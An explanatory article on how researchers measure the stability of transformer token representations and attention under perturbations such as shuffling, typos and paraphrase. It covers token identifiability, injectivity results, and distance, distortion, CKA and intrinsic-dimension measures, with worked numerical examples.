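# Stability of token representations and attention patterns under input perturbation as measures of transformer robustness

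## What does it mean for a transformer's internal state to be stable?

A transformer is a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and revises them step by step so that each word's vector reflects the words around it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. When someone edits the text, for example by misspelling a word or changing the word order, the numbers inside the network also change. Measures of internal stability quantify that change. Researchers use them as evidence about robustness, which roughly means that a model keeps working when its input varies in ways that shouldn't matter.

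The best-known pair of measures comes from *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* (2021), in which Hessel and Schofield shuffled the words of English sentences and compared the internal states of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google researchers, for the original and shuffled versions. Their token identifiability measures how well the vectors of the shuffled words still match the originals, and their self-attention distance measures how much the pattern of connections between words has changed.

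### Tokens, layers and contextual representations

Language models process text as tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, while rare or misspelled words tend to split into several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. The base model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

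A word starts with the same vector in every sentence. Each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vectors in later layers are contextual representations. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows why this is needed with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one "because it was too tired" and the other "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and to the road in the second, so a single fixed vector for "it" could not represent both meanings.

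Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three short vectors from every token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. Suppose a head is updating "bit" in "the dog bit the man". It multiplies the query for "bit" entry by entry with the key of each token and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for "bit" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole sentence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V:

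A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

The table A, called the attention matrix, has one row and one column per token. If the row for "bit" were 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 (invented numbers), this head would draw mostly on "dog" and "man" when updating the verb. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for a single sentence.

That formula does not depend on word order. If the tokens of a sentence changed places, the weights would be the same but in different rows and columns. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added information about position to the input vectors. BERT does this with position embeddings, which are learned vectors, one for each position. Its input for each token is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks which of two text segments contains the token. Many other models instead encode the distance between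 tokens in the attention step.

Without position information, an encoder like BERT would produce the same vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". This would make it perfectly stable when words are shuffled, but also unable to represent who bit whom.

### Encoders and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder, so every token can draw on every other token, to its left and to its right. In a decoder-only model, such as those in the GPT family, each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The model sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. Such models generate text from left to right, and Jurafsky and Martin call them the most common language models in use today. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which trained matched pairs of the two designs, notes that many people still use encoders for classification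 and retrieval.

The difference affects any stability score. If the last word of a sentence changes, every vector above the input layer in BERT may shift. In a decoder-only model, every vector before the edit stays exactly the same at every layer, because no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. For example, a left-to-right model computes the vector for "it" in the chicken sentences before reaching "tired" or "wide", so that vector is the same in both. An average over all tokens will therefore look more stable the later the edit falls in the sentence. The first token's attention row is also uninformative, since that token can attend only to itself and the weight is always 1. A decoder-only model can thus get a better score than an encoder for reasons unrelated to robustness.

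### Comparing a clean run with a perturbed run

Nearly all the measures share one experimental design. A researcher runs the original sentence (the clean input) through a trained model with fixed parameters and stores the vectors from every layer and the attention matrices from every head. The researcher then does the same with an edited version of the sentence (the perturbed input). Because the model is the same both times, any difference between the two sets of numbers comes from the edit, apart from rounding in the hardware.

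Before comparing two runs, the researcher has to match each token in one to its counterpart in the other. Shuffling makes this fairly easy. In Hessel and Schofield's example, "the movie was great" becomes "movie the great was", and each word has an obvious match. They reorder the rows and columns of the shuffled input's attention matrices to follow the original word order, so that the weight from "great" to "movie" is in the same cell of both matrices. The researcher can then compare the vectors layer by layer and the attention head by head.

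Typos are harder to handle because they can change the number of tokens. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is one token, and its misspelling "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg". The perturbed sentence is then longer than the clean one, so some of its tokens have no counterpart, and any measured change could come from the misspelling or the extra token. To separate the two, Tsuji and colleagues added a third version of each input, spelled correctly but split into as many tokens as the misspelled one ("y" and "oung"). A response that appears with the typo but not with the split spelling has more to do with the typo itself.

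Token-by-token alignment mostly fails for paraphrases. "The man was bitten by the dog" contains "was" and "by", which match nothing in "the dog bit the man". Researchers usually compare one vector from each run that can represent the entire text instead. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used the special marker that opens every BERT input. For three left-to-right models, they used the full stop at the end, because only the final token in such models can reflect the whole sentence. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compared original and rewritten exam questions at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. This method shows that the state at that point changed, but not which words caused the change.

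### Measuring similarity by angle

Most of this research compares representations, which are vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, using cosine similarity. This measure depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The calculation multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lengths.

Multiplying the matching components of (3, 4) and (4, 3) gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1, although one vector is twice as long as the other. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

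Straight-line distance can rank the same pairs differently. The points (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a perfect cosine but lie 5 units apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) lie only about 1.4 apart. The angle may be the better measure of whether a token is still recognizable, because Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found evidence that in BERT the information about which input token a vector came from lies mainly in its angle.

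A few very large entries can almost entirely determine the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, even though their second entries are opposites. If the first entry is close to 100 for every sentence, it doesn't help distinguish sentences, and the high score is almost no evidence of stability. To prevent this, Denning and colleagues rescaled each entry using its average and spread over a large collection of text before comparing sentences. A raw cosine of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated sentences would score in the same layer.

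### Stable internals, stable output and correct output

"Robustness" can refer to at least three properties. Internal stability means that the vectors and attention weights change little when the input changes. Output stability means that the model gives the same answer. Correctness means that the answer is right. These properties don't always occur together. We can show this by asking a model who got bitten in the sentence "the dog bit the man" and then editing the sentence in three ways.

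| Edit | Perturbed input | Right answer | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | the dog bti the man | the man | Yes |
| Paraphrase | the man was bitten by the dog | the man | Yes |
| Role swap | the man bit the dog | the dog | No |

The typo and the paraphrase are surface edits, which don't change the meaning, so a user wants the model to be stable under them. The role swap is a meaning-changing edit. It keeps every word of the original and moves only two, yet a model that answers "the man" both times has made a mistake. Its internal state ought to change too, at least in whatever part carries the roles, because the model computes its answer from that state. A network that produced the same vector for every input would be useless, but it would get a perfect stability score on all three edits.

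We should not expect complete internal stability, even under surface edits. In the upper layers of a left-to-right model, a token's vector mostly represents the token likely to come next. The next token may be a verb after "the dog" at the start of a sentence, and may well be a full stop after "by the dog", so the vectors for "dog" should differ even when the dog has done the same thing in both sentences. It is reasonable to expect the part of the vector that carries the meaning to survive the edit, but a similarity score over the full vector does not isolate that part. Denning and colleagues tested essentially this by comparing "the lawyer saved the author" with its passive form and with "the author saved the lawyer". In all four of their models, overall similarity depended more on the grammar of the sentences than on who had saved whom.

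A transformer's output can also stay the same when its internal state changes. Hu and colleagues observe that two rewrites of a question may both change the internal state substantially while only one changes the answer.

A stable output can be consistently wrong, and accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording them turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80 percent, but a fifth of the answers have changed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the answers to up to 23 percent of questions switched between right and wrong. On a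 set of school mathematics problems, taking GPT-3.5's most common answer across all the wordings raised its accuracy slightly, from 80.6 to 82.1 percent, but that answer differed from its answer to the original wording on 12.7 percent of the problems.

### Why look inside at all?

When the goal is stable and correct answers, it is often simpler to measure the answers than the vectors. But an output score does not show where in the network an edit took effect, or whether an early disturbance faded in later layers. Asking the model directly has problems too. Denning and colleagues point out that a question such as "what is the agent of this sentence?" also tests whether the model can handle the word "agent", and that the model may use a shortcut to answer correctly.

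Tsuji and colleagues looked inside language models to study how they handle typos. They gave the models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan", with and without typos, and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They then looked for neurons, single units within a layer, that were more active for the misspelled input than for either the clean or the split version. Many of these neurons were in the early layers of the Gemma 2 models, but in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 many were in the late layers. To check that the neurons mattered, they switched off the 0.5 percent that responded most strongly to typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86 to 73 percent, compared with 87 percent when they switched off the same number of random neurons. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100 to 84 percent, so these neurons evidently do more than repair spelling.

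## How is token identifiability computed, and what does a score mean?

Token identifiability measures how well we can match the words in a sentence to the same words in a shuffled version of it using only their BERT vectors, relative to matching them at random. Hessel and Schofield compute it separately for each layer.

### The calculation

In their example, "the movie was great" becomes "movie the great was" when shuffled. Each version has four vectors at any given layer. The calculation starts with the cosine similarity between every clean vector and every shuffled vector, which fills a table of 16 cells. The numbers below are invented.

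| Clean word | shuffled "movie" | shuffled "the" | shuffled "great" | shuffled "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| movie | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| was | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| great | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Next, an algorithm pairs each clean word with one shuffled word, using every word exactly once. It picks whichever of the 24 possible arrangements has the highest total similarity. Standard methods for solving this linear assignment problem don't need to try every arrangement, which matters for longer sentences because 20 words can be paired in more than two quintillion ways.

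In this table, the pairing with the highest total matches "movie" (0.90) and "great" (0.85) correctly, but it matches clean "the" with shuffled "was" (0.75) and clean "was" with shuffled "the" (0.72). Its total is 3.22, compared with 3.10 for the fully correct pairing. Assignment accuracy is the share of pairs in which both members are the same word, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

Hessel and Schofield then divide by the accuracy that chance would give. To estimate it, they fill the table with random numbers between 0 and 1 and solve the assignment again. For four different words this gives 0.25 on average, so the score for this shuffle is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A single shuffle may be unusually easy or hard, so they draw 32 random shuffles of each sentence and average the accuracy over them. In symbols:

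ID(x, l) = E[AA(M(x), M(X′))] / E[AA(M(x), R)]

Here M(x) holds the vectors for sentence x at layer l, X′ is a random shuffle of x, R is a set of random vectors, AA is the assignment accuracy, and E is an average.

The rule that each word can be used only once affects the result. Suppose the row for "was" had been 0.35, 0.60, 0.45, 0.80. Clean "the" would still be closer to shuffled "was" (0.75) than to shuffled "the" (0.70), so it would be mismatched if every word took its nearest match. But the correct pairs for "the" and "was" now add up to 1.50, and the swapped pairs to 1.35. The algorithm therefore matches all four words correctly, and the score is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

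### Chance level, ceiling and sentence length

When every cell of the table is an independent random number, each of the 24 possible pairings for four words is equally likely to have the highest total, so each word has a one in four chance of being matched with its true partner. With t different words the chance is 1/t per word, so the expected number of correct pairs is t × 1/t = 1, however long the sentence is. For four words, 9 of the 24 pairings have no correct pairs, 8 have one, 6 have two and 1 has all four, which gives an average of (8 + 12 + 4) / 24 = 1. Exactly three is impossible, because the last word would have only its true partner left.

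Dividing by 1/t is the same as multiplying by t. So for a sentence without repeated words, token identifiability is simply the average number of words that the algorithm matches correctly:

ID = AA / (1/t) = t × AA

The ceiling is therefore t. A perfect match scores 4 for a four-word sentence and 20 for a twenty-word sentence.

Hessel and Schofield divided by chance to avoid a bias toward short sentences, where random pairing gets a larger share of the words right. But the division introduces a bias toward long ones. Brunner and colleagues give average lengths for two datasets that often supply such sentences. Examples average 11 tokens in CoLA, which tests judgments of grammaticality, and 39 in MNLI, which asks whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. If a model matched 90 percent of the tokens in both datasets, and no token occurred twice in an example, it would score 9.9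 on CoLA and 35.1 on MNLI. A score of 9.9 on MNLI would mean the model matched only about a quarter of the tokens. Within a single dataset, long sentences also influence the average more than short ones.

This makes the published scores hard to interpret on their own. Hessel and Schofield's scores for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, are roughly between 16 and 19.5. These are far above the chance level of 1, but we can't tell from them alone whether they are close to perfect. Their graph therefore includes a dashed line for unshuffled sentences. A sentence compared with itself has a similarity of 1 for every correct pair, so it should match perfectly. The line shows the maximum score for their sentences, and a score's distance below it is more informative than the score itself.

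For comparisons between datasets, it would be better to report the raw accuracy with the chance level c, or to rescale it as (AA − c) / (1 − c). The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match at any length. In the worked example, the score is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.33.

Repeated words lower the ceiling. Hessel and Schofield count a pair as correct if both tokens are the same word type, so in "the dog bit the man" either "the" can match either "the". Each of them has a 2 in 5 chance of a correct match, and the other three words each have a 1 in 5 chance. Chance accuracy is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.28, and the ceiling is 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6 instead of 5. In general, if word w occurs n_w times among t tokens:

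chance accuracy = Σ n_w² / t², ceiling = t² / Σ n_w²

A text with many repeated function words therefore has a lower maximum than an equally long text with a varied vocabulary. The rule also hides some confusions, since the score doesn't drop if the algorithm matches the "the" modifying "dog" with the "the" modifying "man".

### What high and low scores mean

A score can be high even when the vectors have moved. For example, a sentence has two words whose clean vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and after shuffling their vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so both have turned by 53 degrees. The cosine similarity between each word's two vectors is only 0.6, and the second word's clean vector is closer to the first word's new vector (0.8) than to its own. But the first word's clean vector has a similarity of −0.8 with the second word's new vector, so the swapped pairs add up to 0, while the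 correct pairs add up to 1.2. Both words are therefore matched correctly, and the score is at its maximum.

Token identifiability can also fall when the vectors barely move. If two words have nearly identical vectors, a tiny shift is enough to swap their matches. For example, if the correct pairs have similarities of 0.985 and the swapped pairs 0.990, both matches are wrong even though the vectors have hardly moved. The score depends on how far the vectors move compared with the gaps between different words, so measuring the movement itself requires a separate measure of distance.

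A few very large shared entries can inflate an average cosine. Token identifiability is less sensitive to this inflation because adding the same amount to every cell of the table raises the total of every pairing equally, so the best pairing stays the same.

If a model's vectors depended only on the word, every shuffle would match perfectly and the score would be at its maximum. If they depended only on position, the algorithm would pair each vector with the one in the same position, and a match would be correct only where the shuffle left a word in place. No word keeps its place in "movie the great was", so this shuffle would score 0. But a random shuffle leaves one word in place on average, so the average score over many shuffles would approach 1. Real models fall between these two extremes. A high score means that word identity influences the vectors more than whatever changes with word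 order does. Whether that is good depends on how much the task relies on word order.

### Edits other than shuffling

The definition relies on the fact that a shuffled sentence has exactly the same words as the original. Most other edits break this.

If we replace "movie" with "film", the new sentence has no "movie" to match. The algorithm may well pair "movie" with "film", which is sensible, but the rule about word types would count this as an error. The accuracy could never exceed 3 out of 4, even if the two vectors were identical. A researcher could instead count "film" as the correct partner because it is in the same position. That is reasonable, but it measures something different, namely whether the substitute has taken over the role of the original word.

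An insertion makes the table rectangular. "The movie was really great" has five vectors for the four clean words, so one has no partner. Each clean word has a 1 in 5 chance of a correct match under random pairing, and the ceiling is 5 although only four words can be matched. A typo can cause more problems because it may split one token into several. The researcher then has to average the vectors of the pieces, choose one of them or leave the word out, and each choice can give a different score. Such measurements can still be useful, but a paper that reports token identifiability for typos or synonyms needs to state its chance level and its rule for what counts as a match.

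### A different measure with the same name

Brunner and colleagues had already used the term "token identifiability" in 2019 for a different quantity, which we can call the input-token recovery rate. They ran unedited text through BERT, took the vector at some position in some layer, and tested whether they could identify the input token that had started at that position.

To do this, they trained a function g for each layer that converts a hidden vector into a guess at the original input vector. They then looked for the input vector in the same sentence that was nearest to the guess:

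recovered token = nearest input vector to g(hidden vector)

The recovery rate is the share of tokens identified correctly. The data were 408 examples, containing 21,723 tokens, from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs for testing paraphrase detection. 70 percent of the data was used to train g, 15 percent to decide when to stop training, and 15 percent to test it, with no sentence split between these groups. A linear g, in which every output entry is a weighted sum of the input entries, recovered 93 percent of tokens from BERT's last layer. Random guessing would recover about 2 percent.

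The learned function makes a large difference to recovery. When Brunner and colleagues looked up the nearest input vector directly instead, recovery worked well up to layer 4 and then fell steadily. A function trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70 percent of tokens from layers 11 and 12, although one trained on layer 12 worked well on all the earlier layers. So the information about the input token mostly survives, but the vectors encode it differently as depth increases.

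A token can remain identifiable even when it contributes little to its own hidden vector. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in an input affects an output, to estimate each input token's share of the influence on a hidden vector. At the last layer, the token at the same position as the hidden vector had a median share of 10.7 percent, and for 30 percent of positions some other token had more influence.

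The 93 percent figure is not a pure measure of word identity, because BERT's input vectors include position embeddings. A hidden vector that encoded only "fifth position" could lead to the correct input vector without any information about the word. Earlier research found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, but recovery stays high throughout the model, so Brunner and colleagues think position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

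| | Token identifiability (Hessel and Schofield) | Input-token recovery rate (Brunner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A sentence and its shuffled versions | The original text only |
| Comparison | Clean hidden vectors with shuffled hidden vectors | Hidden vectors with input vectors |
| Learned function | None | Linear map or small neural network |
| Matching | One-to-one across the whole sentence | Each token separately |
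| Scale | Multiple of chance, with a ceiling that depends on length | Percentage |

A model could have a high recovery rate but do badly on token identifiability. Suppose each vector had a large part for position and a small part for the word. Cosine similarity would mostly reflect position, so token identifiability would be close to 1. A learned function could still use the small part to recover the word, so the recovery rate could be close to 100 percent. High recovery shows that the information is somewhere in the vector, which is a much weaker property than stability under shuffling.

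### The injectivity theorem

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026, first released in October 2025) proved that decoder-only models almost surely give different prompts different last-token states. A function is called injective if no two inputs share an output. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the model's random weights at the start of training.

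The theorem covers all prompts up to a fixed maximum length. It assumes that the starting parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the model's components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy.

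In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two different prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They construct one setting of the parameters for which the two states differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly drawn parameters therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same state. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Finally, they show that training by gradient descent can't squeeze a region of parameters with volume into the set where collisions occur.

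Imagine a toy model with a single parameter θ, whose state is θ² for one prompt and θ for another. The two states are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 1, which has zero probability if θ is drawn at random between 0 and 2. But if θ were 1.001, the states would differ by only about 0.001.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states and found no identical pair. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then selected the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model, again without a collision. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states at every position by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the model reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered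 all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long.

The theorem implies that in a decoder-only model, a typo, a synonym or a doubled space that changes the tokens will almost surely change the last-token state, so stability has to be judged by the size of the change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from the hidden states to the model's output probabilities, which must then also differ between any two prompts. The model's answer can still be stable. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.700 for one wording of a question and 0.701 for another, and answer "Paris" both times.

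### Distinct states can be very close together

The theorem guarantees only that last-token states differ, which is a very weak requirement because it sets no lower limit on the distance between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 prompts had last-token states 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. Both distances satisfy the theorem because neither is zero.

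von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calls the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a set the separation margin, and proves that the states can tolerate disturbances of up to half this margin. The argument is simple. If two points are a distance m apart and each moves by less than m/2, they can't meet. If each can move by more than that, both can reach the midpoint. For the Llama prompts, any disturbance of less than 0.31 at the last layer would keep all the states distinct.

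The margin is larger in the later layers largely because the vectors themselves get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the margins by the average vector length in each layer, the scaled margins were roughly constant across layers in the Llama 3 and Qwen models he tested.

One such disturbance is the rounding that happens when a computer stores a number. Von Strauss rounded the last-token states of these models to different levels of precision. He found no collisions with 8 bits per entry, but with 4 bits, which allow only about 16 different values, 1,713 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had identical states. Rounding moves each entry by at most half a step, so it moves a vector with d entries by at most √d/2 steps. Collisions are therefore impossible if the step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the margin. For Llama's 4,096 entries, that limit is 1/64 of the margin. His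 4-bit steps were larger than this in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. He set the step size from the largest entry in the layer, so a few extreme values would have made the rounding coarser for every other entry.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their 4-bit models. This doesn't conflict with the other result, because they rounded the model's weights and left the states at a higher precision.

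Some prompts become hard to separate even without such deliberate rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated. It proves that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, provided that the position information fades with distance. The states may remain different in exact arithmetic, as the injectivity theorem requires, but computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so smaller differences can disappear. The model must then respond to both sequences in the same way. The paper links this to failures at counting and copying. In one test, Gemini 1.5 was given a long row of ones followed by a single zero and asked for the last digit.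 It began to answer "one" when the row had about 300 digits.

The states of longer prompts are not necessarily closer together. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differed, and found that the lowest values of this ratio fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. But he sampled pairs of mostly unrelated texts, which differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with prompt length and the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. His result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing one word in a long prompt.

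Crowding can also make input text harder to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer by adjusting an artificial input vector until the model produced the observed state, then looking for real tokens nearby. With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, they recovered 97.5 percent. Most errors involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close to many others. The correct token was usually near the top of the candidate list, so the hidden state still contained the information, but the search had selected a nearby token instead.

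Two states that are far apart may still produce similar outputs, because the direction of the difference matters too. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) removed a 128-dimensional part of the middle-layer state in Mistral-7B and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was only 0.06. When Bell kept only that part, it was at least 5, which means the predictions were ruined. The pattern was reversed in the older GPT-2 models, so researchers need to measure which parts of a state matter for prediction in each model.

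## How far do representations move, and how does the change spread through the layers?

Token identifiability can stay at its maximum even when every vector in a sentence moves a long way, so other measures are needed to tell how far the vectors move. The usual ones are distances between vectors, a standardized distance called distortion, centered kernel alignment and intrinsic dimension. They often disagree because each is unaffected by some kinds of change.

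### Distances between single vectors

The simplest way to measure how far a token's representation moves is to compute the cosine similarity or Euclidean distance ‖h′ − h‖ between its vector h for the clean input and its vector h′ for the perturbed input. Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance is hard to compare across layers because the vectors get longer with depth in many models.

The Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed representations can grow across layers even when their cosine similarity stays the same. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) ran 100 school mathematics problems through Qwen-2.5-3B and replaced the last token's vector at layer 26 with a random one. The average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors was 0.001 at both layer 26 and layer 35. The Euclidean distance between them rose from 121.8 to 466.7, mainly because the clean vectors grew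 in length from 86.2 to 309.2.

Dividing by the clean length removes most of this effect:

relative change = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

If a vector's length stays the same, a relative change of r corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − r²/2, so a change of 0.5 means a cosine of 0.875. The relative change between two vectors of equal length at a right angle is √2, or about 1.41, the same as for the random replacement at layer 26 (121.8 / 86.2 = 1.41).

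### Distortion of a whole sentence

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, needed one number for an entire sentence. They were rearranging words to test whether BERT and similar models are sensitive to phrase structure. Their distortion score takes four steps:

1. Standardize each feature (each entry of the vectors) by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from a large collection of English sentences.
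2. Undo the permutation, so that each word in the perturbed sentence lines up with itself in the original.
3. Subtract one table of numbers from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm.
4. Divide by √(Td), where T is the number of words and d the number of features, so that long sentences and large models don't automatically score higher.

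In symbols, with Z for the clean table, Z̃ for the perturbed one and P for the permutation:

distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

The result is how far an entry typically moves, in standard deviations. Suppose a sentence has two words and two features, and the standardized vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 2) before the edit and (1, 0) and (−1, 2) after it. Two of the four entries have moved by 1, so the Frobenius norm of the change is √2 and the distortion is √2 / √4, or about 0.71.

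Alleman and colleagues interpret a score near √2 to mean that the representation has changed as much as if it had been redrawn at random. After standardization, each entry has variance 1, so the difference between two independent entries has variance 2. The Td squared differences then add up to about 2Td, and dividing the square root of that sum by √(Td) gives √2. More generally, if the clean and perturbed entries have correlation ρ, the expected score is about √(2(1 − ρ)), so a score of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

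The distortion can exceed √2, and a lower score doesn't always mean that more information has survived. If an edit moved every vector to the average of the collection, all the standardized entries would be 0 and nothing would distinguish one word from another. Yet the distortion would be only about 1, less than for a random redraw.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangement of the tokens relative to each other instead of the position of each one. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, use this version:

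CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

A holds the clean vectors and B the perturbed ones, with one row per token and each feature's average over the tokens subtracted. The norms are again Frobenius norms. CKA is easier to understand as the cosine similarity between two tables of token similarities, one containing the dot products between all pairs of clean vectors and the other containing those between all pairs of perturbed vectors. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no clean feature is correlated with any perturbed feature across the tokens.

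CKA therefore does not detect any change that preserves the arrangement of the vectors. If a single rotation turned every vector in a text by 53 degrees, each token's cosine similarity with its original vector would be only 0.6, but CKA would be exactly 1. Whether that counts as stability depends on what uses the vectors. A new probe trained on the rotated vectors would do as well as before, but the model's next layer has fixed weights and would respond differently.

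CKA can also be high for unrelated representations when there are few tokens and many features. For two unrelated tables of independent random numbers, each with 128 tokens and 768 features, the expected score is roughly 768 / (768 + 128), or 0.86. The features in a real model are correlated, which lowers this baseline, but a CKA of 0.9 on a short text may still be weak evidence of similarity.

### Intrinsic dimension

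Each point on a piece of string in a room has three coordinates, but its distance along the string is enough to locate it, so the string has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Similarly, a language model's vectors may each have 768 entries and still lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

Chan and colleagues estimate this with a method called TwoNN. For each token's vector, they measure the distance r₁ to the nearest other vector and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and compute μ = r₂ / r₁. With N vectors, the estimate is:

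d = N / Σ ln μ

The method works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, which leaves more room for a second point just beyond the nearest one. The second-nearest point is typically 2.7 times as far away as the nearest on a line, but only about 1.1 times as far in ten dimensions. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

Chan and colleagues report the change in estimated intrinsic dimension between clean and perturbed text. This measure doesn't require matching tokens, but it doesn't show where the vectors are, so a perturbed text could have entirely different vectors from the clean one and the same intrinsic dimension. A rise or fall is neither good nor bad in itself.

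The table compares how the measures respond to some simple changes.

| Change to a text's vectors | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Distortion | CKA | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All double in length | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All rotate in the same way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All shift by the same amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two tokens swap vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

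### Features that dominate the score

CKA subtracts each feature's average, so large entries that every token shares can't inflate it as they inflate cosine similarity. But a feature that varies a lot between tokens can still outweigh all the others.

For example, suppose four tokens each have two features. The first feature is 30, −10, −10 and −10 in both runs. The second changes a great deal, from 0, 1, −1 and 0 in the clean run to 0, 0, 1 and −1 in the perturbed run. CKA between the runs is 0.999998, but it would be 0.25 without the first feature.

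Chan and colleagues therefore find the five features that vary most in the clean run and remove them from both runs before computing CKA. This is sensible, but the choice of five is somewhat arbitrary, and the model may rely on some of the removed features. Distortion instead gives every feature the same weight, but then a feature that barely varies, and that the model may hardly use, counts as much as any other.

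### When the tokens no longer line up

All the measures except intrinsic dimension require matching each perturbed vector with its clean counterpart. If a typo turns "young" into the tokens "you" and "neg" in "the young swan sleeps", a comparison by position matches "swan" with "neg" and "sleeps" with "swan". The scores for these positions will be poor even if the vectors for "swan" and "sleeps" have hardly moved. A typo near the start of a long text can misalign every token after it.

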